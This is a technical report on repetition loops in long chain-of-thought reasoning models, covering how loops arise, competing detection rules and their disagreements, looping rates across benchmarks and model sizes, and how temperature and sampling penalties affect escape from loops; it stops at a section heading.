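# Looping in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning: Its Internal Signatures, Detection and Treatment

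## What a reasoning loop is, and the parts of a model it involves

A reasoning loop is a failure in which a language model working through a problem in writing stops making progress and repeats itself, often until it reaches its output limit. Loops are best known in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain of thought for one problem is called a reasoning trace. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

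Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) show a clear example of a loop in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They gave a small open reasoning model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, Problem I-7 of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. In the problem, the twelve letters A to L are randomly grouped into six pairs. Each pair, in alphabetical order, forms a two-letter word, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The model must find the probability that the last word contains G, write it as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and give m + n.

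The model restates the problem and correctly counts the ways to pair the letters, 12!/(2⁶·6!) = 10,395. It first gets stuck on how a pair becomes a word. It gives DC as the word for the pair (D, C), corrects this to CD, and a few lines later writes DC again. It then repeats, in slightly different words, that the word is the two letters in alphabetical order. It gets out of this loop, observes that the last word is the largest of the six, and restates the whole question several times in those terms. It then starts on the pairs that contain G, but within a few lines it returns to the sorted pair, and this time the wording stops changing. The model repeats "Therefore, the word is the same as the pair sorted" until its budget of 30,000 tokens runs out.

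It never reaches the short step of recognizing that if the last word contains G, no pair can have both its letters from H to L. That condition leaves 2,520 of the 10,395 pairings. In 600 of them, G is paired with one of the letters A to E, so the last word begins with F and doesn't contain G. The other 1,920 give a probability of 128/693 and an answer of 821.

The trace contains two kinds of loop. Semantic loops occur in the middle, where the model repeats the same idea or step in different words without making progress. A verbatim loop occurs at the end, where the model repeats the same span of tokens back to back, usually until the token budget runs out. The loop onset is the position where the first verbatim repeat begins.

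A trace that loops until it hits the cap on its length uses every token available to it and usually gives no answer. The cap is the token budget set by the operator or, if there is none, the context window, which is the most text the model can take into account at once. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model often took longer to run than its 7-billion-parameter relative because it hit the cap much more often.

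Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 200 older AIME problems with a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model finished its reasoning on 113 problems, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and got 96.5% of them right. It didn't finish within the limit on the other 87, and got only 11.5% of those right. An unfinished trace can still be marked right because the grading script takes the last number in it when there is no final answer. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training data ended, the model finished 11 and got them all right, but got none of the other 19 right.

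Oladri and colleagues estimate that aborting the traces that would never finish could save about 43.5% of the computation, but that figure is the share of traces. By their own averages, the 87 unfinished traces used about 65% of all the tokens. They sorted traces by whether they ended, so some of the 87 may have been long attempts that were not looping when the 10,000-token limit cut them off.

The problem persists in newer models. In tests of *ExpConCAD* (2026), a system that turns descriptions of shapes into CAD models, Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until its context window was full in 8.5% of samples under one configuration and 10% under another. GPT-5 never did this in the same system. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models that never stopped reasoning on some prompts and whose benchmark scores were near zero without a length cap.

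### From scores to a token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over every token j in the vocabulary.

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. If only three tokens are possible, with logits 3, 2 and 0, their probabilities at T = 1 are about 71%, 26% and 3.5%. The top token becomes more likely at lower temperatures, so the probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.2% at T = 0.5, compared with 55%, 33% and 12% at T = 2. Temperature never changes the ranking, only how often the model picks a lower-ranked token.

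Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score. People also call it "temperature 0" because the top token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. The I-7 trace comes from greedy decoding.

Under greedy decoding, the same text should always lead to the same continuation, but small numerical differences between runs can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. When Pipis and colleagues had a larger model continue the I-7 trace greedily five times from the same point, they got two different continuations. With sampling, there is always some chance of a different token. Chen and Wang (2026) prove in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that temperature by itself never removes the last exit from a loop. However, most deployed systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which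 can remove an exit.

Next-token entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), measures in bits how widely the probability is spread at one step. If one token has all the probability, H is zero. In the example above, H is about 1.03 bits at T = 1, compared with 1.58 for three equally likely tokens. Entropy is low whenever the model puts nearly all the probability on one token, whether or not that token is sensible. After the final loop in the I-7 trace begins, the highest next-token probability climbs towards 1, so entropy falls towards zero even though the text is at its least useful. Oladri and colleagues point out that because entropy describes a single step, a high value at token 50 reflects uncertainty about token 51 and does not predict whether the trace will ever end.

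### Hidden states, layers and attention

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes the logits through a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, which each layer revises in turn. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into the logits for the next token.

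DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has 28 layers and produces one hidden state per layer for each token, so a trace of 10,000 tokens has 280,000 hidden states, each made up of 3,584 numbers. Researchers study only some of these states, and much of the disagreement between studies comes from which ones they chose.

A layer has two main parts, a feed-forward network and attention. The feed-forward network (also called an MLP) processes each token's vector separately, and researchers call its individual units neurons. Attention lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens. It compares the current token with each earlier one, gives each earlier token a weight so that the weights sum to 1, and adds the weighted mixture of their information to the current token's vector. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and different heads weight the text differently.

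The feed-forward part processes each token's vector separately, so a sentence written 500 tokens ago can influence the next word only through attention. Any explanation of why a model repeats earlier text must involve attention.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's hidden states. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight, then add the results and a constant to get a score, w·h + b. To build a probe for loops, researchers collect traces, label each stretch as looping or normal, fit w and b to separate the two, and test the probe on traces not used in the fitting. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, average the hidden states over each sentence and treat a score above zero as a sign of a loop. Xie and colleagues read only the hidden state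 at the blank line after each paragraph, so their probe takes very little compute to run.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Xie and colleagues call models "self-aware" of their loops based on such a probe, which is a stronger claim than a linear classifier can support.

Steering changes hidden states in order to change behaviour. A steering vector is a direction v in the space of hidden states. During generation, the operator adds a multiple of v to the hidden state h at some layer, giving h + a·v, where a sets the strength and sign. A common way to find v is to take the difference between the average hidden state from looping text and the average from normal text. If adding or removing v changes how often loops occur, then hidden states along that direction have some causal effect, which a probe alone cannot show.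 The change lasts only as long as the operator keeps applying it. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, make a similar but permanent change by editing the model's weights.

### Distillation, text degeneration and induction heads

OpenThinker3-1.5B learned to reason by distillation, in which a smaller model (the student) is trained on reasoning traces generated by a larger one (the teacher). Its teacher was QwQ-32B. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are often studied in looping research, are students of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen and Llama models of various sizes.

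Language models repeated themselves long before reasoning models appeared. In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to neural text degeneration, the dull or repetitive output that language models produce when the decoding method sticks too closely to the most probable text. They proposed nucleus sampling, or top-p, which samples each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. The problem eased over the following years as models grew and their training data improved, but Pipis and colleagues say it returned in severe form with reasoning models.

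An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022. The simplest version takes two heads. A head in an early layer adds to each token's vector a record of the token just before it. At a token A, a head in a later layer attends to positions whose record matches A and raises the logit of the token it finds there. If the text has contained "A B" once, the next A makes B more likely. Models need this for ordinary work, such as spelling an unusual name the same way twice or reusing a variable in code. It is also an obvious possible cause of verbatim loops, where every token has an earlier copy whose next token can be copied. A head of this simple kind matches tokens rather than ideas, so it explains less about semantic loops.

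### What different authors call it

The literature has no agreed name for looping, and several of the names in use cover different ground.

| Name | Used by | What it covers | Plain equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word salad | Xie and colleagues | Exact repeats, repeats with slight changes, endless listing of cases | Verbatim and semantic loops together |
| Circular reasoning | Duan and colleagues | Repeated sentences ("statement loops") and repeated digit patterns ("numerical loops") | Mostly verbatim loops, with the semantic loops that lead into them |
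| Tight loop | Lazaridis and colleagues | A short phrase repeated to the end of the budget | Verbatim loop |
| Soft loop | Lazaridis and colleagues | A list that keeps its numbering while its entries become identical | A near-verbatim loop, in which only the number changes |
| Non-convergence | Oladri and colleagues | Any trace that does not end within the budget | Wider than looping |

A small Gemma 4 model produced a soft loop when Lazaridis and colleagues asked it to list the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly correct, and entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans".

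Duan and colleagues chose a new name because they hold that circular reasoning differs from the old degeneration. On their account, the repeated text serves as a logical premise for its own recurrence. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a company post from July 2026, treats the two as the same phenomenon without arguing for it. It cites the 2020 work on degeneration and introduces the label "doom loop" for when a model emits a span and repeats it until the context window is full.

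Lazaridis and colleagues use "doom looping" for a different failure from Liquid AI's "doom loop". In their larger Gemma 4 models, with verbatim loops mostly gone and more tokens available, they saw thousands of tokens of self-correction that never settled, as the model revisited and rephrased one fact it could not recall. The wording may change each time. For simplicity, this report uses "doom looping" only for that failure and calls Liquid AI's doom loop a verbatim loop.

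## Deciding whether a trace is looping, and counting loops

Researchers have no standard test for a loop, so each group writes its own rule. Two rules applied to the same outputs can give counts that differ more than twofold. A published looping rate therefore depends on the rule as well as on the model, the task and the decoding settings.

### The rules in use

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens) appears at least 20 times anywhere in the response. For ordinary instruction-tuned models, which write less, the threshold is 10.

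This rule detects short loops late and can't detect very long ones. If a model repeats a unit of p tokens continuously, the same 30-gram recurs every p tokens, so the repetition must run for 30 + 19p tokens before the rule detects it. For a unit of 8 tokens, that is 182 tokens, or about 23 copies. For a unit of 1,600 tokens, such as a whole failed attempt at the problem, it is 30,430 tokens, which exceeds the 30,000-token limit for the reasoning models in these tests.

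Lazaridis and colleagues define two types of loop. A tight loop is a unit of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats verbatim at least three times at the very end of the output. A soft loop is at least four consecutive lines that are identical apart from list markers, capitalization and spacing. Liquid AI looks for a span that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters.

Duan and colleagues define loops of digits and loops of sentences separately in LoopBench, a test set they built to provoke loops. For digits, they multiply the length of the repeating unit in tokens by the number of repeats, and count the output as a numerical loop if the product is above 500. For sentences, they count how often a unit of one or more sentences repeats, and compare that count with a cut-off chosen by trial.

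Xie and colleagues compare meaning as well as wording. They split a trace into chunks at blank lines and turn each chunk into a vector with a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. A chunk counts as word salad if its similarity to any earlier chunk is at least 0.99. This method measures the share of the text that is word salad, whereas the other rules classify the whole output. It compares every chunk with all the earlier ones, which Xie and colleagues consider too slow to do during generation.

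A second language model can also judge the trace. Lazaridis and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether outputs were repetitive. Pipis and colleagues gave GPT-5 a list of the key insights for one AIME problem and asked whether each continuation contained any of them. This check measures progress, which no text-matching rule does, but someone has to list the insights for every problem.

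### One trace under each rule

Take an invented trace in which a model is working on a number puzzle:

> The number is even, so its last digit must be even.
>
> Wait, an even number can only end in an even digit.
>
> Let me check. The final digit can't be odd, because the number is even.
>
> So the last digit must be even.
>
> So the last digit must be even.

Suppose the last sentence appears eight times in all, each time as its own paragraph, and then the output hits its limit. The first three paragraphs are a small semantic loop, and the rest is a verbatim loop whose repeating unit is about 8 tokens.

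| Rule | The three rewordings | The eight identical sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Same 30-gram at least 20 times | Missed | Missed, as it would take about 23 copies |
| Unit of 5–40 tokens at least three times at the end | Missed | Flagged from the third copy |
| Span at least four times over at least 60 characters | Missed | Flagged |
| Chunk similarity of at least 0.99 | Almost certainly missed | Flagged from the second copy |
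| A model as judge | Depends on the question | Flagged |

Small changes to the trace alter these results. If the model stops repeating after the eighth copy and writes something new, the tight-loop rule no longer applies, because it only covers the end of the output. If the eight sentences are all in one paragraph, the similarity rule treats them as one long chunk with no similar chunk before it, so it probably misses the loop. The final loop in the I-7 trace is inside a single paragraph like this.

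None of the text-matching rules catches reworded loops. Xie and colleagues chose an embedding model because reasoning models often repeat themselves with slight changes, but their similarity threshold of 0.99 allows only very slight ones. A lower threshold would catch more semantic loops, but it would presumably also flag more ordinary algebra, where consecutive steps look similar.

The same gap appears in real outputs. When the larger Gemma 4 models doom looped, some runs eventually settled on a short correction template, which Lazaridis and colleagues' detector flagged. In other runs, the model kept rewording its statement that it must be hallucinating and should start over, and the detector counted those runs as free of loops.

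### How much the choice of rule matters

In 2026, Lazaridis and colleagues ran their own detector and Liquid AI's on the same 400 outputs from Qwen3.5-4B. Their detector flagged 74 outputs as looping and Liquid AI's flagged 181, so the two disagreed on at least 107. Nobody independently labelled the outputs by hand, so we can't tell which count is more accurate.

Human readers labelled a separate set of 81 outputs, mostly from Gemma 4 models asked for factual lists, without knowing what the detectors had found. The first two judgments agreed on 69 outputs, and a third settled the other 12. The final labels classed 44 of the 81 outputs as repetitive.

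Lazaridis and colleagues' detector flagged 41 outputs, of which 36 were among the 44 repetitive ones. Its precision (the share of flagged outputs that were repetitive) was 0.878, and its recall (the share of repetitive outputs that it flagged) was 0.818. Liquid AI's detector flagged only 27 outputs, 26 of them correctly, which gives a higher precision of 0.963 but a lower recall of 0.591.

Liquid AI's detector flagged fewer outputs than the other detector on one set and more than twice as many on the other, probably because the two sets contained different kinds of output. Of the 18 repetitive outputs it missed in the audit, 12 were soft loops, for which the other detector has a separate rule. The Qwen3.5-4B prompts came from the mixture Liquid AI uses to train models not to loop. On outputs like those, the tight-loop rule would miss a repeated passage that is longer than 40 tokens or isn't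 at the very end.

Lazaridis and colleagues picked the 81 outputs partly by what their detector had found, so the audit figures don't apply to ordinary use. The readers were looking for repeated text, and would probably have marked as negative an output that rephrased the same doubt for a thousand tokens. The recall of 0.818 therefore doesn't measure how well the detector finds semantic loops.

GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the final human labels on 75 of the 81 outputs. Its kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.852 out of a maximum of 1. A strong model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reader on this narrow question.

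Counting loops also misses many failures. Of the 400 Qwen3.5-4B outputs, 305 ran to the token limit, and even Liquid AI's detector left at least 124 of those unflagged. Some of these may have been semantic loops, and others may have needed more tokens. A claimed cure for looping should therefore be judged by the share of outputs that finish as well as the share that loop.

Changing a rule's thresholds can change the number of loops it counts. Pipis and colleagues counted the loops in their own results again with different settings. The figures below are for greedy decoding on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

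| Model (tested in 2025) | 10-gram, 10 times | 30-gram, 20 times (their rule) | 30-gram, 60 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 89% | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74% | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64% | 37% | 22% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 84% | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72% | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 49% | 4% | 3% |

The loosest setting flagged nearly half of QwQ-32B's responses as looping. Pipis and colleagues read the responses that only this setting had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms. In one typical case, the solution kept using the expression (33/(2√14))y because the problem called for it.

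### Repetition that is not a loop

Some correct answers are repetitive, and loop-detection rules can flag them by mistake. One divided by seven is 0.142857142857..., with the same six digits repeating forever. Suppose a user asks for a long expansion and the model gives it correctly, using one token per digit. The tight-loop rule flags the answer if it has at least 18 digits. Liquid AI's rule flags it at 60, the 30-gram rule at 144, and LoopBench's rule for digits just after 500.

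Lists and code cause similar problems. A list of the parties of US presidents, one per line, correctly has "Republican" four times in a row for Grant, Hayes, Garfield and Arthur, which meets the definition of a soft loop. Four identical rows of a matrix in a program also meet it. In the audit, four of the detector's five false alarms came from lines the model had written while checking a list. Stripping the formatting left these lines with no content, so they all looked the same. The fifth false alarm came from a long row of separator characters.

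The similarity rule needs only one earlier match, so it can mistake brief repetition for a loop, which is the opposite weakness to the 30-gram rule's. Xie and colleagues located the point in each trace where repetition seemed to begin, and measured the share of word-salad chunks before and after it. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation on AIME 2025 at temperature 0.6, only 14% of the chunks after that point were word salad. In most of these traces the model had apparently repeated itself briefly and moved on. Under greedy decoding the share was 82%, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a loop.

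### LoopBench

LoopBench has 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are high-precision arithmetic: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, path planning on a grid, and logic puzzles about what each person knows. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and Duan and colleagues kept those that need long derivations, typically more than 100 steps. A standard instruction tells the model to write out every step.

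Repetition is likely under these conditions, and some of the problems make it hard to avoid. Duan and colleagues set the limit for digits at 500 because, they said, no problem requires more than 500. But one of their sample problems requires the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9999, so the correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point, which counts as a numerical loop for any model that writes one token per digit, as Qwen models do.

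Two more of the seven sample problems have no valid answer. The path-planning problem asks for a route from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9) on a four-dimensional grid, moving one step along one axis at a time and avoiding every point, except the start and the goal, whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Each step changes the sum by 1, so every route has to pass through a forbidden point where the sum is 3.

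In the logic puzzle, sixteen people stand in a 4 × 4 grid, and each can see the other numbers in their row. They know that every row adds up to 50, so each could find their own number at once by subtraction, but the puzzle says that nobody can do so for 35 rounds. A good solver would point out the contradiction, but a model that treats the puzzle as solvable may well keep trying. If many of the 700 problems are like this, LoopBench partly measures how well a model detects impossible tasks.

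The table gives LoopBench rates for some of the models in the January 2026 paper. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 with a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens already used. The API models used their providers' default settings.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
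| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 19.1% | 37.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 16.9% | 24.6% | 41.4% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 22.0% | 5.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Reasoning | 13.7% | 8.7% | 22.4% |
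| Phi-4-reasoning | Reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Base | 13.5% | 2.1% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruct | 17.9% | 2.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | API | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | API | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | API | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
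| Qwen-Plus, thinking | API | 14.0% | 1.1% | 15.1% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking | API | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |

Numerical loops occur at similar rates in base, instruct and reasoning models. Statement loops occur at rates of 3% or less in base and instruct models, but at 4% to 45% in the open reasoning models. The API models, which date from 2025, had few statement loops even with thinking turned on.

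The same open reasoning models looped on at most 10% of AIME 2025 problems at this temperature. That is at most three of the 30 problems, so differences between models mean very little.

### Rates on AIME and GPQA-Diamond

Pipis and colleagues report much higher looping rates on AIME because they used greedy decoding and no repetition penalty. In their tests, 37% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's responses looped. Duan and colleagues found a rate of 10% for the same model on AIME 2025, using a temperature of 0.1, a repetition penalty and a different rule for identifying loops. Looping rates therefore mean little when reported without these settings.

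Distilled students loop more than their teachers. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses and its teacher QwQ-32B in 4%. Pipis and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each problem, but greedy responses to the same problem are nearly identical, so the effective sample size is closer to 60, the number of problems. That means the student looped on about 18 problems and the teacher on two or three. The gap is too big to be chance, though the teacher's measured rate could easily have been 2% or 8%.

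Harder problems produced more loops in OpenThinker3-1.5B but fewer in the Phi-4 reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each AIME exam by how often the model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the hardest third with the easiest third. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The Phi-4 models often found the answer, began to present it, and got stuck repeating that they would produce it in plain text. This can only happen after a model has solved the problem, so it had more chances to happen on easy problems.

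Xie and colleagues measured how much of the text is word salad. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, under greedy decoding in 2025, the shares of tokens were:

- 63% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B
- 62% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B
- 57% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B

These figures of about 60% are shares of tokens. The share of traces that looped could be much lower, because looping traces are much longer than normal ones. Suppose one trace in ten loops for the last 28,000 of its 30,000 tokens, and the other nine finish normally in 4,000 tokens each. Then 42% of the tokens are word salad, although only 10% of the traces looped. The share of tokens is useful for estimating wasted computation, but estimating how often users meet the problem requires the share of traces.

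The share of chunks that are word salad also rises with difficulty, as on AIME. Under greedy decoding, the 7-billion-parameter model's share was 24% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 52% on AIME 2025 and 73% on GPQA-Diamond. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had a higher share on all three.

### Rates on models released in 2026

Lazaridis and colleagues gave four Gemma 4 models eight requests for factual lists, such as the noble gases or the episodes of *The Wire*. Each model answered each request 16 times, half with thinking turned on. The detector flagged 51 of the 512 outputs, or 10%. Outputs were capped at 1,536 tokens, so the count misses any loop that would have started later.

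Looping rates for individual prompts varied widely around that average. When answering without thinking, the smallest model, E2B, looped in seven of eight attempts to list the constellations. In a second round with new random seeds, the four models looped in 46 of 256 outputs on reworded versions of the prompts that had caused looping. They never looped in 128 attempts to list the US states or the chemical elements.

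Liquid AI reported in July 2026 that an early checkpoint of its LFM2.5-2.6B looped on 10.2% of completions for hard maths and coding prompts, close to the rate for Qwen3.5-27B in the CAD system described earlier. The figures don't show that current models loop about a tenth of the time, because they come from different prompts and different rules for identifying loops, and researchers who study looping tend to choose prompts that cause it. The 181 or 74 loops in 400 outputs from Qwen3.5-4B also come from such prompts.

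### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues conclude that larger models loop less. Within the R1-Distill-Qwen family, the looping rate on AIME falls from 76% at 1.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion, and the ordering is the same on GPQA-Diamond. Duan and colleagues conclude from LoopBench that looping does not correlate significantly with model size, and therefore that it comes from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity.

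Most of this disagreement disappears when numerical and statement loops are counted separately. In the Qwen3 models, the total loop rate on LoopBench hardly changes with size (29% at 8 billion parameters, 27% at 14 billion and 31% at 32 billion) because statement loops fall from 10.4% to 4.3% between the smallest and the largest model, while numerical loops rise from 18.9% to 26.4%. At temperatures 0.1 and 1.0, statement loops also fall and numerical loops also rise, but the rise is larger than the fall. AIME problems don't require writing out hundreds of digits, so Pipis and colleagues would have seen mainly statement loops, which become rarer with size.

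It is less clear why numerical loops increase. Larger models may be more likely to follow an instruction to write hundreds of digits, while smaller ones stray from it or stop early. Some of the extra loops may be correct answers, like the 700 zeros.

Pipis and colleagues also compare models within a family, which share most of their training, while Duan and colleagues compare models across families. Duan and colleagues' main example, R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is small but loops on only 15% of LoopBench, whereas R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is the same size, loops on 41%. Training evidently matters at least as much as size, but this doesn't rule out an effect of size. In the R1-Distill-Qwen family, LoopBench's own looping totals fall as the models get larger at all three temperatures.

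The measured gap between models also depends on the rule for counting loops. When Pipis and colleagues required 60 copies of a 30-gram instead of 20, the looping rate for the 32-billion-parameter distillation dropped from 37% to 22%, while the rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter one barely moved. The smaller model's rate went from about twice the larger model's to more than three times. The larger model's loops must have had longer units or started later, so fewer copies fitted into the token budget.

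Gemma 4 is an exception to the pattern of larger models looping less than smaller ones in the same family. With thinking on, the 31-billion-parameter model looped in 13 of 64 outputs, compared with 6 of 64 for E2B. With thinking off, the 31-billion-parameter model looped once and E2B seven times. The larger model's loops came mainly from episode titles it couldn't recall and kept trying to correct. Extra capacity helps a model take the next step in a proof but doesn't help much when the model needs a fact it never learned.

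## Choosing temperature and sampling penalties

When a reasoning model loops, temperature is the first thing to check, because loops are much more common under greedy decoding. Developers warn about this in their model cards, the documentation published with a model. In 2025 DeepSeek and Qwen recommended a temperature of 0.6. For some newer models the recommendation is 1.0, which Qwen combines with a penalty on tokens the model has already used.

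### What developers recommend

For DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". Presumably the lower limit is meant to prevent repetition and the upper limit incoherence. When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, it didn't list temperature among the changes to its advice, and it used 0.6 in its own app.

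Qwen, Alibaba's AI group, released QwQ-32B in March 2025. An early version of the *QwQ-32B* model card recommends a temperature of 0.6 instead of greedy decoding to avoid endless repetition, with top-p at 0.95 and top-k (the number of most probable tokens kept) between 20 and 40. A later version adds a presence penalty between 0 and 2 as another remedy, but warns that high values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. The GitHub page for *QwQ* warns more strongly against greedy decoding, saying never to use it "under any circumstances", and recommends no repetition penalty.

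Qwen kept the temperature at 0.6 for Qwen3-8B. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, a copy of the model card, warns in capitals against greedy decoding, which can worsen performance as well as cause endless repetition.

The advice changed with Qwen3.5. For the 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for general reasoning, and a temperature of 0.6 with no presence penalty for precise coding. It recommends the same settings for the 2-billion-parameter model, but in another mode it raises the penalty to 2.0, the top of the range it gave for QwQ. DeepSeek has also moved to a temperature of 1.0, with top-p at 1.0, for its V4 Pro model, according to Together AI, which hosts open models.

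| Model | Temperature for reasoning | Other advice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.5–0.7, ideally 0.6 | Run several tests and average them |
| QwQ-32B | 0.6 | No greedy decoding; presence penalty of 0–2 against repetition |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | No greedy decoding |
| Qwen3.5, general tasks | 1.0 | Presence penalty of 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5, precise coding | 0.6 | No presence penalty |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.0 | Top-p of 1.0 |

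A high temperature combined with a presence penalty is a stronger defence against repetition than QwQ's default settings, so the move to a temperature of 1.0 doesn't show that newer models are less likely to loop. Qwen also used both settings when it benchmarked the 2-billion-parameter model, so anyone who omits the penalty is testing a different configuration.

Model cards can also be inconsistent. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the Hugging Face user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B card gives both top-p 0.95 with top-k 20 and top-p 1.0 with top-k 40 for the same non-thinking mode. That difference can determine whether a model is able to leave a loop.

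### How the settings work

The softmax formula gives a simple rule for comparing two tokens, A and B:

p(A)/p(B) = exp((z(A) − z(B))/T)

Only the gap between their logits and the temperature matter. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap.

The three sampling penalties change the logits of tokens that have already appeared, usually before the software applies the temperature. In these formulas, z is the old logit, z′ is the new one, and n is the number of times the token has appeared:

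- **Repetition penalty θ:** z′ = z/θ if z is positive, and z′ = z·θ if z is negative. A value of 1.0 turns it off.
- **Presence penalty α:** z′ = z − α if n is at least 1. The penalty is the same after one use as after a thousand.
- **Frequency penalty β:** z′ = z − β·n. The penalty grows with every use.

In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the presence and frequency penalties apply only to tokens the model has generated, while the repetition penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt.

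Suppose a model is in a loop and has only two possible next tokens. The token that continues the loop has a logit of 10, and the token that would end it has a logit of 6. The table shows the chance of sampling the token that would end the loop.

| Penalty | Rival is new, T = 1.0 | Rival is new, T = 0.6 | Both used before, T = 1.0 | Both used before, T = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.13% | 1.8% | 0.13% |
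| Repetition, 1.15 | 6.3% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| Presence, 1.5 | 7.6% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.13% |

Even a small chance of sampling the rival at each token adds up over a long loop. If the loop is 8 tokens long and the gap is 4 at every token, the chance that the model repeats the loop ten more times without sampling the rival is 23% at a temperature of 1.0 and 90% at 0.6. Even at 0.6, the model would almost certainly sample the rival within a 30,000-token budget. A loop that lasts that long under sampling must therefore have a much wider gap, or the software is discarding the rival.

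The gap widens in real loops, as the rising probabilities in the I-7 trace show. Suppose it reaches 12. At a temperature of 1.0 with no penalty, the chance of sampling the rival falls to about 1 in 163,000 per token. A presence penalty of 1.5 narrows the gap to 10.5 and raises the chance to about 1 in 36,000. The model would then need an average of about 36,000 tokens to leave the loop, which is more than the whole budget. At a temperature of 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 40 million, even with the penalty.

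#### Why the presence penalty often cancels out

If the token that continues the loop and the token that would end it have both already appeared, the presence penalty subtracts 1.5 from each logit and the gap between them stays the same. This is common in a long trace, because a model usually leaves a loop by writing an ordinary word such as "But", "Now" or "Wait", and after a few thousand tokens it has used most of those words. The penalty is more likely to help early in a trace, or when the token that would end the loop hasn't appeared yet.

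The penalty makes every token the model hasn't used more likely, even those that make no sense in context. Qwen3.5-2B has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens, and a trace uses only a small fraction of them. Many of the rest belong to other languages, which probably explains the language mixing that Qwen warns about.

#### Why the repetition penalty is hard to tune

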